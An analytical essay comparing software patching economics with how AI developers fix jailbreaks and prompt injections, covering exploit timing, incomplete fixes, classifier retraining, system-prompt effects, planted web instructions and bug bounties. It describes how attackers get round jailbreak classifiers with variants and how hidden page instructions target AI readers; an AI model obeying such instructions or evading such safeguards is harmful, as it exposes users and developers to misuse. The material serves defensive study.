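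Meanwhile, anyone can study the Linux patch, and the flaw could remain on phones for months. Shehada and Qian gave a publicly available OpenAI model the patches and asked it to write attacks. The 17 that worked took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 each. Including failures and the initial screening, the cost was $1,692 per working attack. Each attack had to start from an app already on the phone, so it could not take over a stranger's phone by itself.

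### Paying users to accept updates

Patching slowly can be sensible for a user but bad for everyone else, like the pollution in Anderson's comparison. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* (August, Dao and Kim, 2018) models this choice. Users weigh the cost of testing and installing a patch, which studies put at around $1,000 per server, against the risk of attacks that spread between unpatched machines. That risk rises with the number of unpatched machines.

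Take 1,000 companies with one server each, of which 400 do not patch. There is a 50% chance of an attack. If one comes, each unpatched company has a 40% chance of being hit, equal to the unpatched share, and a hit costs $4,000. The expected loss for an unpatched company is

0.5 × 0.4 × $4,000 = $800.

Patching would reduce the company's own expected loss by about $800, which is less than the $1,000 it would cost, so the company doesn't patch. But patching would also lower the unpatched share to 39.9% and reduce the expected loss of each of the other 399 unpatched companies by $2. It would therefore prevent about $1,600 of expected losses for $1,000, but only half of the benefit would go to the company paying for it.

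August and colleagues propose that software makers charge for the right to refuse updates. Customers could pay full price and decide when to patch, or get a discount for a version that updates automatically. Automatic updates have a cost too, because a patch that the customer has not tested may break something. If the company in the example expects such breakage to cost $900, it still prefers to do nothing, but a discount of a little over $100 would lead it to choose automatic updates.

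In the model, this pricing can make software more secure and more profitable, but it does not always benefit society. When automatic updating costs users little, the maker may set prices that drive some customers away from the software altogether. The pricing does the most good where few people currently accept automatic updates.

Failing to install a patch can be very expensive. Microsoft patched a Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers that had not installed the patch, and a month after that, NotPetya spread through the same flaw. NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk $200 million to $300 million.

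### How soon attacks begin

Attackers now often exploit software flaws within days of publication. Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to exploit in the third quarter of 2026, and found an average of three days between publication and exploitation. It found that 71% of exploitation began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers could use 34 of the 43 flaws without logging in or getting a user to do anything.

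Google measures the time from a patch's release to the first exploitation of the flaw. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for a long time can greatly lower this average. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it, the average is also minus seven.

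Installing a patch quickly still helps after attacks have begun, because other attackers join in. Help Net Security describes a case in which at least two groups were exploiting a flaw before the patch came out and three more started afterwards.

Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He examined 1,656 flaws in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its listing. But this figure is better evidence of how long flaws remain worth attacking than of when attacks start, because a flaw can enter the catalogue long after the first attack. The agency also only started the catalogue in 2021, so older flaws were bound to have long gaps.

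These averages all leave out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked, which are the great majority. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) likewise found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws. An organisation that takes 107 days to install most patches may suffer no harm from the delay if it can recognise the few flaws that need a patch within days.

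Most attacks do not yet seem to involve AI. Rapid7 found AI in 8% of the reports of malicious activity it tracked. Shehada and Qian's experiment suggests this could change, because their attacks needed only a published patch and an ordinary paid model.

### Fixes for hosted models

Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so the installation interval almost disappears. In the opening example, this would remove the 87 days the customer took to install the fix.

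Users also cannot refuse a bad jailbreak fix. A company can hold back a software patch that breaks its systems, but programmers using Fable 5 had to accept the extra false positives as soon as Anthropic switched on its new classifier. August and colleagues would say that these users have no patching rights, although they were not offered a discount for giving them up.

Fixes can be delayed even on hosted models. A fix that requires retraining the main model comes as a new version, and businesses often stay on an old version for months so that their products keep behaving the same way. A developer can avoid this delay by putting the fix in a classifier that screens every version.

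Attacks probably also begin very soon after a jailbreak is published. An attacker who reads about a software flaw often has to write a program to exploit it, but a published jailbreak prompt may only need to be copied. If someone publishes a jailbreak before the developer knows about it, people can use it until the developer fixes it. How quickly the developer produces a fix therefore matters more for a hosted model than for most software.

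There is little evidence about how quickly a jailbreak fix reaches users. The best-documented case is Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. On 30 June 2026, 18 days after the US government imposed its export controls, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocked the jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't say when it received Amazon's report or when the classifier was ready. Fable 5 had been public only since 9 June, so if Amazon's researchers were using the public version, no more than 21 days passed between the report and the announcement. The fix must have taken less time, because government researchers had tested it before the announcement.

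OpenAI has described a much faster response. In 2025 it said it had fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user, within one business day of a report from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's testers had combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a prompt injection, so OpenAI had faulty code to correct, whereas Anthropic had to train a new classifier. Two cases are weak evidence, but a discrete flaw probably takes less time to fix.

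These cases are also hard to compare because a software company can measure the time until its patch removes the flaw, but a distributional flaw is never removed at one definite moment. A developer might lower a classifier's threshold within two hours, blocking many harmless requests, and finish a more accurate classifier three weeks later. It could truthfully report either as its response time. To make that figure meaningful, it would have to publish both times, along with the share of attacks and of harmless requests that each change blocked.

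Developers publish little about how quickly jailbreak fixes reach users. Anthropic's ledger gives dates for the software flaws its models found, but the company's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak doesn't say when the jailbreak was reported or fixed. There also seems to be no set of jailbreak response times comparable to the data that Moody's and Verizon use for software.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures immediately against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The promise takes effect once the company has confirmed a jailbreak's severity. The announcement sets no deadline for that confirmation or for fixing less severe jailbreaks.

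### Open-weight models and agent software

Some users of an open-weight model may never install a fixed version. A business that uses such a model to read its email has a reason to install a version that better resists prompt injection, though it may be as slow to do so as organisations are to update other software. August and colleagues' discount cannot work on people who keep an old copy to misuse it, because it relies on the user having something to lose from staying unpatched.

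Open-weight models also limit how long a fix to a hosted model remains useful. Moody's cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the most advanced models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, down from six to ten months. If the gap is four months, a jailbreak that stays open for 18 days lasts for about 15% of the time before attackers can get the same capability from an open-weight model.

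The other exception is the software that connects models to files, accounts and company systems. Much of it uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and has since handed to an independent foundation. In November 2026 researchers at Alt Security, a cybersecurity company, said they had found dozens of flaws in products built around MCP. Makers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of those reported privately had not yet been fixed, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026).

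Most of the flaws came from how individual developers had used MCP, not from the protocol itself, so no central patch could fix them all. One was in an Amazon Web Services product that lets an AI system work with a customer's cloud account. Amazon confirmed the flaw on 27 October and told customers to upgrade. Customers had to install a patch, as they would for other software, even if the model they used ran on its developer's servers.

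This delay also affects the limits that David C recommends placing outside the model to defend against prompt injection. The software that enforces them often belongs to a third party or runs on the customer's machines. If the software has a mistake, the model's developer cannot fix it, and every customer who has installed the software has to update it.

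## Whether fixes last

The case against fixing jailbreaks rests partly on the assumption that each fix removes only a small part of the supply of attacks. How much a fix removes depends partly on what happens after the developer deploys it. A fix can fail in three ways: it may not cover the whole flaw, attackers may get round it with a variant (a changed form of the original attack), or a later version of the product may no longer include it, so that the original attack works again.

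All three happen in software. Stone (2022), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, reviewed the zero-days that attackers used in the first half of 2022. In Windows and in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, programmers had blocked the route that a demonstration attack took but left the underlying error, and attackers reached it by another route. Programmers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, in 2013, reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganising the code, and fixed it again in early 2022 after attackers had started using it. An Internet Explorer flaw that attackers exploited in 2020 was a variant of three earlier ones, all of which attackers had also exploited, according to the security news site WeLiveSecurity (2021).

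### Incomplete patches and variants in software

Most software patches work. Among more than 4,000 security patches in 682 open-source projects, about 7% did not completely remove the vulnerability, and nearly 5% broke something else in the software. These figures, from 2017, count only the failures that somebody noticed, so the true share of incomplete patches is probably higher.

Incomplete security fixes are easy to overlook. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) describes a collection of 2,626 such fixes in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The researchers used patterns from this collection to build a search tool, and found two more incomplete fixes that nobody had reported. Linux programmers have since corrected both.

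Project Zero counted how many of the zero-days that attackers exploited were closely related to already known flaws.

| Period | Exploited zero-days detected | Related to earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| First half of 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The figures for 2020 come from Stone (2021), *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, and those for all of 2022 come from Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*. The numbers are small, so the apparent sharp rise is uncertain. If each year is treated as a random sample, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 47% for 2020 and from 26% to 58% for 2022. The definition also changed a little, since the 2020 figures count flaws "closely related" to publicly disclosed ones and the 2022 figures count variants of reported ones.

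The 7% and the 41% are compatible because the first is a share of fixes and the second is a share of attacks. Suppose software makers fix 10,000 flaws in a year and 700 of the fixes are incomplete. If attackers build 17 of their 41 zero-days from those 700, then 9,983 of the 10,000 fixes have led to no known attack, yet variants still make up 41% of the attacks. A patch nearly always removes the flaw it targets, but attackers can also learn from it where programmers made a mistake and may have made another, which can save them a lot of work. WeLiveSecurity quotes Stone as saying that some of the 2020 attacks needed a change of only a line or two of code.

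Stone concluded that more thorough patching could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first half of 2022. That is true of those particular attacks, but the number of victims would probably have fallen by a smaller share. An intelligence agency that could no longer use a cheap variant of an earlier flaw could have bought an unrelated zero-day instead. Better patching would still have raised the agency's costs, and some attackers with less money might have given up.

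Flaws that an incomplete patch leaves behind can stay in a program for a long time. In large open-source projects, a vulnerability remains in the code for about four years on average before programmers fix it, though the average ranges from about two years in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of discovery is about the same every year, however old the flaw is. For a four-year average, that chance is about 22%. An attacker who finds such a flaw can therefore expect it to stay usable for another four years, unless using it reveals it. The average excludes flaws that nobody has found yet, some of which will turn out to be much older.

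### How well jailbreak fixes work on variants

A 7% rate of incomplete fixes has no equivalent for jailbreaks, because every fix for a distributional flaw is incomplete. A better measure is how much less often attacks succeed after the fix, both with the reported jailbreak and with similar ones.

Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Rapid Response*. They assumed that a developer had seen only one example of each of several jailbreak strategies. A language model generated many similar prompts from each example, and the developer used these to improve its defences. The best of the five methods tested, a classifier trained on the generated prompts, cut the success rate of the observed strategies by a factor of more than 240 and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15.

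Both reductions are large, but they would affect an attacker very differently. If a jailbreak works half the time, a 240-fold reduction means it works about once in 480 attempts, and an attacker needs about 333 attempts for an even chance of success. After a 15-fold reduction it works once in 30 attempts, and the attacker needs 21. An attacker willing to switch to a variant would lose perhaps half an hour.

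Still, the 15-fold reduction came from the classifier getting much better at stopping jailbreaks it had never seen, and a software patch can't normally do the same for unknown vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence against the premise that each fix removes little of the supply of jailbreaks.

An important limit of the experiment is that the variants existed before the fix, so nobody had designed them to beat it. Real attackers can keep changing a prompt until the new classifier lets it through, and testers found ways past Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers.

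Anthropic reported that its Fable 5 classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it gave no figure for variants of the technique. If the classifier stopped 99% of attempts using the original technique but only 50% of its variants, the fix would barely hinder an attacker who knew a few variants.

### Retraining a detector every week

A classifier can also become less effective without anyone targeting it, because the jailbreaks in circulation change. Piet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Jailbreaks Over Time*, using ten months of conversations between real users and language models. Detectors did worse on jailbreaks that appeared after their training.

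Retraining offset most of the decline. Each week the detector labelled the new conversations without human help, and the researchers retrained it on those labels. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the detector that wasn't updated.

A detector can improve by learning from its own answers because most jailbreaks change gradually. This week's version looks enough like last week's for the detector to recognise it, and training on it prepares the detector for next week's. This fails when a technique is completely new, because the detector will label it harmless and then train on the wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second method, which checks whether a suspicious piece of text makes a model answer questions it should refuse. This method missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) but caught some new ones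 that the retrained detector had not recognised.

These results describe ordinary users, many of whom presumably copied prompts found online. Experts who invent their own jailbreaks and keep them secret would leave few examples to learn from. For the larger group, a fix can last, but only if the developer keeps paying to maintain it. Unlike a patched line of code, which stays correct until somebody changes it, a jailbreak detector needs regular updates even if the developer changes nothing else. Automatic labelling keeps these updates cheap, although someone still has to check that the updated detector does not block more harmless requests than before.

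### How the model's instructions affect a jailbreak

A jailbreak that fails in a developer's tests may work in a customer's product, because the customer has given the model different instructions. Businesses usually write a system prompt, text that tells the model what role to play and how to behave. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much these instructions affect jailbreaks in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*.

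They used seven open-weight models and three published methods for generating jailbreaks. For each model, they generated the jailbreaks with no special system prompt, then sent exactly the same text under five system prompts that each gave the model a different personality. None of these prompts mentioned safety, and the models still refused every harmful request that came without a jailbreak.

In the most extreme case, the success rate rose from 2% to 58%. Rates could also fall by nearly as much, and one model's went from 54% to 2%. No personality was consistently dangerous. On the same model, the instruction that added 56 percentage points for one kind of jailbreak added four for another and none for the third. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by banning a few kinds of system prompt.

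Park and colleagues also report that in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the jailbreak more successful than with no special prompt. That is about as many as luck alone would produce. If all six conditions (the five personalities and no special prompt) were equally safe, one of the personalities would still have the highest success rate five times in six, or in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the largest changes is much better evidence of an effect. In a further test with 15 role descriptions of the kind that users share with each other, the success rate ranged from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% without them.

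A jailbreak's success rate in the default setting can be a badly misleading measure of a fix. Suppose a jailbreak works 2% of the time in 90% of a model's uses and 58% of the time in the other 10%. The average is 7.6%, but an attacker who can choose the setting succeeds 58% of the time. Customers can also rewrite their system prompts at any time, so a jailbreak could start working again in a product even if the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

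The models in the experiment were small and mostly old, and they had no safety classifiers. Changing the system prompt would not affect a classifier that reads only the user's request. Commercial models with several layers of protection may therefore vary less from one system prompt to another, but their developers would have to test them under many prompts to find out.

### The Inception jailbreak

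The best-known case of a fix that may not have lasted involves "Inception", one of two jailbreaks described in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon published this notice on 25 April 2025. It lists eight services that Inception affected: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought their reach pointed to a weakness that many AI systems share.

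The notice doesn't make clear which services changed, or when. CERT/CC writes that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the notice's list of vendor responses contains only one statement. It is from DeepSeek, which promised to keep improving its model's security in general and did not mention a specific fix. The list gives DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", although the same notice names its service among those affected. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X are listed as "Unknown" with no statement, and Microsoft is not listed. Some of the companies may have told CERT/CC about their fixes privately.

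The researcher who named the jailbreak has since told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* what happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic* (2026), an article on the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr, summarises his account. He had worked with people from CERT/CC and found seven ways to jailbreak large language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he tried Inception again, and Claude was vulnerable to the same prompts. He also says that Anthropic did not answer his messages about it.

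This account gives only one side, and it could have several explanations. "Resolved" may have meant only that Anthropic had closed the report, perhaps because it considered the jailbreak minor. Anthropic may have protected the version of Claude it was selling at the time but not later ones. Or the fix may have made the jailbreak rarer without stopping it. If a fix had cut the success rate from 90% to 5%, a researcher who made 20 attempts would still have a 64% chance of seeing it work at least once. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what Anthropic changed, which versions of Claude the researcher used and how often the prompts failed.

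The researcher argues that even the most basic blacklist would have caught the prompts. He is right about the exact wording, but changing a few words would probably defeat such a list. The stronger criticism is that a developer should notice when an attack it has already recorded starts working again. Software companies use regression tests for this. After fixing a flaw, they keep the attack and run it against every new version to check that nobody has undone the fix.

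Regression tests take more runs for a language model than for ordinary software, because a jailbreak that fails once may work on another try, but they are still cheap. If a stored jailbreak fails 299 times in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it works less than 1% of the time under the test conditions. Testing 1,000 stored jailbreaks this way takes about 300,000 runs. Assuming each run costs half a cent, the developer would spend about $1,500 on every new version, or $15,000 if the test is repeated under ten different system prompts.

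So if Inception did come back because of an oversight, the cost of testing would be a poor excuse. Fixing what the tests find costs more, because a developer may have to retrain the model or accept more false positives. The developer might reasonably decide that a low-severity jailbreak isn't worth fixing, but then it would be misleading to label the jailbreak "resolved".

### Instructions planted on web pages

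Prompt injections planted on websites can outlast any particular version of a model. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive collected in October 2025. They found 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

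Most of these instructions don't look like attempts to harm a user. In the archive, 80.6% came from the website's own operator. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve or damage someone's reputation. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers don't display to visitors.

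An AI developer can't remove a planted instruction from somebody else's website. The instruction stays there until the site's operator takes it down, and in four cases out of five the operator wanted it there. The developer can only make its own system ignore the instruction, and that fix has to work in every later version for as long as the page exists.

So far, instructions embedded in pages seldom work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing such instructions. When software had reduced the page to plain text, smaller models followed the instruction up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, so that a model could tell a heading from a hidden comment, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. A system would have about an even chance of obeying at least one instruction after reading nine such pages at the 8% rate, or about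 350 at the 0.2% rate.

The drop shows that a developer can get substantial protection from how it prepares a page, without changing the model. But this protection is easy to lose. An engineer who later strips pages down to plain text, perhaps because shorter inputs cost less to process, could make planted instructions several times more effective without realising that the page structure had been a safeguard.

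The success rates were also low partly because the instructions were crude. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the search could find only those that matched a list of 3,963 known phrases. It would have missed an original instruction, which might have worked more often. In the public competition that Zou and colleagues described, where contestants adapted their attacks to the target, about one attempt in 30 worked. The web figures suggest that most models now resist old and widely copied injections fairly well, but they are little evidence of how models handle new ones.

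### Figures that exist only for software

Software researchers can estimate how often patches are incomplete, what share of exploited flaws are variants of earlier ones, and how long flaws stay in the code. Nobody appears to have published such figures for jailbreaks in commercial models. Peng, Piet and their colleagues measured how well particular defences work in experiments, but not how many of the fixes developers have made still hold.

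The closest equivalent to the 7% would be the share of jailbreaks marked as resolved that work again a year later. Developers already have the reports and could repeat the attacks. They would first have to agree on what counts as working, since one success in 1,000 attempts may be acceptable for some subjects but not others.

Project Zero's count of variants would be easier to copy, and could be improved on. Software makers learn about a zero-day only if somebody catches an attacker using it, and they hardly ever see failed attempts. A company that hosts its own model can record every request. It could count how many of a month's successful jailbreaks were variants of something it had already fixed. It could also count the variants that the fix had stopped, which would help show how well the fix was still working.

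Lifetimes are the hardest to translate, because a model has no dated lines of code. But a developer that has kept its old models could run each newly found jailbreak on all of them. The oldest model on which the jailbreak works would give a rough minimum age for the weakness. A software researcher has to search through years of code changes for the same information. The results would also help show how much fixing achieves. If a jailbreak discovered today also works on every model released in the past two years, none of the fixes made in that time stopped it.

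## Bug bounties and the price of a flaw

Outsiders find many flaws before the developer does. A bug bounty pays them to report those flaws so the company can fix them, and it may keep a flaw from a buyer who would have used it in an attack. It also gives the company some idea of how hard its product is to break. If a $50,000 reward goes unclaimed for years, finding such a flaw probably takes most people more than $50,000 worth of work.

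With ordinary software, the fix alone can justify the price of a bug report, because a correct patch removes the flaw. A company that pays for a jailbreak gets one example of a flaw spread across many possible inputs. The example's value depends on how many other attacks the resulting fix stops.

### What software companies get for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that, over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. Outsiders' reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about $190,000 a year. An employee costing that much would have had to find 167 flaws a year in Chrome, or 63 in Firefox, to match the programme's results.

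Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programmes compared well with hiring full-time researchers. SecurityWeek put the advantage at between twofold and hundreds of times. The range is presumably this wide because the advantage depends on how many flaws a hired researcher would find.

Bounties are cheap partly because companies pay only when someone finds a flaw, so a person who searches for a month and finds nothing is paid nothing. Most people who earned a reward from either programme had earned only one, and the work seldom paid as well as a full-time job.

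Besides the rewards, a company has to pay for someone to read the reports. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), a study of bounty programmes that HackerOne runs for other companies, found that public programmes receive about ten times as many invalid reports as private ones.

Bounty programmes also yield fewer flaws as they get older. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A programme ten times as old therefore receives about 40% as many valid reports a week. Under the 1/t law that Brady and colleagues derived for software testing, it would receive 10%.

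Returns fall faster for an individual researcher. In Maillart and colleagues' data, the chance of finding a kth flaw in the same programme falls as k^-1.85, while the researcher's total reward rises as k^1.40. Their product, the expected payoff, falls as k^-0.45, so by the tenth flaw it is about 35% of its value at the first. Researchers therefore do better by moving to another programme, and companies by attracting new people rather than trying to keep the same ones. Programmes with twice as many researchers found slightly more than twice as many flaws.

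One company's bounty might take reports away from another's if researchers move between programmes. Maillart and colleagues found this effect. In their simplest model, each new programme launched in a month reduced the number of reports to an existing one by about 1.2. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect. Sridhar and Ng's evidence is stronger because they had over 50,000 valid reports, included private programmes, and tried to allow for the possibility that companies start bounties when existing ones are doing well. Competition could still matter for AI developers, since few people can both jailbreak a model and judge whether its answer about a biological weapon is correct.

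### Whether higher rewards bring more reports

Sridhar and Ng estimate that a company that pays 10% more for reports of flaws gets only 1% to 2% more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. They think this estimate is probably too low because they could not account for the severity of the flaws. Even so, it suggests that many people look for flaws to gain experience or a reputation, or because they want to help.

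Google provided a better test in July 2024, when it raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Google researchers Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The elasticity for all flaws was 0.21, close to the earlier estimate. But in the most sensitive products, outsiders found six flaws in the first period and 20 in the shorter second period, and the elasticity was 7.24.

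With so few flaws, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. The result also depends on which reports count as valuable. The elasticity was 2.16 for reports that reviewers singled out for exceptional quality, but only 0.26 for flaws they rated high or critical in severity.

Wang and colleagues found that the increase redirected experienced researchers towards valuable targets and attracted a few very productive newcomers. By their averages, Google spent about $53,000 more a month on flaws in its most sensitive products and received reports of three more, or about $17,600 per extra flaw. That looks like a good price for a company of Google's size. A company that raised every reward by the same percentage might spend most of the extra money on reports it would have received anyway.

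### Buyers who do not want a fix

Exploit brokers pay far more than most bounties do. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Software makers don't have to match these prices to get reports, because many researchers would rather help fix a flaw than sell it to someone who will exploit it.

Some evidence suggests that other buyers draw flaws away from bounty programmes. Sridhar and Ng estimate that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, a large gap when the typical programme received four. Criminals can easily make money from a flaw in a bank's systems, so some people who found flaws may have sold or used them instead of reporting them. But banks may also have had fewer flaws to report, and the estimate is uncertain.

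A defender who buys a flaw keeps it from one hostile buyer, who may then buy another. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarises a study with researchers from MIT and Harvard, which concluded that defenders could reduce attackers' stocks of flaws more efficiently by rewarding tools that help find them. Such a tool may find hundreds of flaws, while a bounty normally buys one. For jailbreaks, the equivalent would be to pay for software that generates attacks, which a developer could run against every new version of its model.

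Even a broker that sells only to defenders can do harm. *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) models a broker that buys flaws from honest finders and sells warnings to subscribers. If an attack using a flaw would cost each company $10,000, and criminals have a 10% chance of finding the flaw themselves, a subscription saves a company $1,000 on average as long as the broker tells only subscribers. If the broker leaks the flaw and criminals are then certain to use it, a subscription saves $10,000, so the broker can charge ten times as much by making everyone who doesn't subscribe less safe.

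Kannan and Telang found that, because of this incentive, an unregulated market almost always leaves society worse off than a coordination centre such as CERT that pays finders nothing. A ban on leaks helps, but even then the market does better than the centre only under certain conditions, since companies that do not subscribe still get no warning. In their model, a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everybody always does better than the market. Paying finders also discourages criminals, who put less effort into finding a flaw when an honest researcher is more likely to find it first.

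These results give reason to be wary of middlemen, but they apply less to bounties that software makers run themselves. When Google buys a flaw in Chrome, it can patch every copy, and it gains nothing by frightening its users.

No public price list for jailbreaks seems to exist. The nearest figures are for chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals. In 2023, the seller of one called FraudGPT was asking $200 a month for a subscription. That isn't the price of a jailbreak, and some such services may use open-weight models that don't need one. But a seller with 250 subscribers at that price would collect $50,000 a month, which suggests how someone could profit from a jailbreak without finding a rich buyer.

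Many people who find jailbreaks publish them on social media, so an AI developer's bounty competes with the attention they get for posting as well as with offers from criminals. A developer may therefore attract more reports by giving finders public credit than by paying them more.

### What AI developers pay for

Bounties that cover AI are growing quickly. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) counted 1,121 programmes that covered AI or had received a valid report about it in the year to June 2025, up 270%. Valid AI reports rose 210% and total rewards for them rose 339%, so the average reward rose about 42%. About two-thirds of the increase in reports came from security problems such as prompt injection, and the rest from safety problems such as misuse.

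OpenAI pays the largest known reward for a jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with a single jailbreak prompt. The first team to do it with several prompts would get $10,000. The following July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and made its biology bounty a permanent private programme. Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement.

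How much the increase helps depends on whom it attracts. If jailbreakers respond to money as the average researcher on HackerOne does, doubling the reward would bring 10% to 20% more reports. At the elasticity Google saw for exceptionally good reports, doubling it would roughly triple the number of reports. The higher estimate may be closer because the programme wants a rare kind of expert, but no one has measured the elasticity for jailbreaks.

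OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. The terms OpenAI (2026) published in March cover prompt injections that make an agent leak a user's data or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may also pay for harmful flaws outside the listed categories if the researcher can point to "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These terms favour flaws that, like software bugs, can be reproduced and fixed individually.

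The 50% rule makes reports easy to check. If an attack works half the time, OpenAI's staff have a 99.9% chance of seeing it succeed at least once in ten tries. If it works once in 30 tries, the average rate in the public competition Zou and colleagues described, they would need 89 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. But an attacker who sent the weaker attack to 3,000 people could expect about 100 successes. The rule therefore excludes attacks that could do a lot of harm, and a distributional flaw may consist mostly of such attacks.

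Anthropic also pays for biology jailbreaks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed Anthropic's top reward as $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic set up a programme for computer security jailbreaks, which pays nothing, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Anyone can send a report to that programme without applying to join.

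Anthropic may lose fewer reports by not paying for them than one would expect, because the number of reports usually depends little on money. But HackerOne's staff told Sridhar and Ng that the best researchers care more about pay than beginners do, so an unpaid programme could receive plenty of reports and still miss those from people with the most valuable skills.

Researchers can also sell some jailbreaks to a third party. Mozilla launched 0DIN in 2024 to buy flaws in other companies' AI models, at initial prices of $500 to $15,000. This gives researchers a buyer when a developer has no programme of its own. If such a buyer also sold warnings to subscribers, it would have the incentive to leak that Kannan and Telang described, and would need firm rules against it.

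The prices paid for AI flaws do not simply track the likely damage. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Claude to help them break into OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI reportedly paid $6,500 for the breach. Its reward for a universal biology jailbreak is nearly eight times as much.

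A reward depends partly on what a company must pay to get the report, so the smaller reward for the Hacktron researchers doesn't by itself show that OpenAI underpaid them or that it considers a biology jailbreak much more dangerous. Many people already look for ordinary security flaws and will report them for a few thousand dollars, whereas OpenAI has to persuade rare experts to spend weeks on a biology test that they may well fail. Paying little for security flaws is still risky if other buyers would pay much more for access to OpenAI's systems.

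### Why most companies exclude jailbreaks

Most AI companies don't pay for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The companies that did mention them treated different kinds of AI flaw very differently.

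| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies nearly always accept a flaw that breaks a familiar security rule, such as by letting one customer read another's data. They are much less willing to pay when the problem is what the model writes. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with records of public AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

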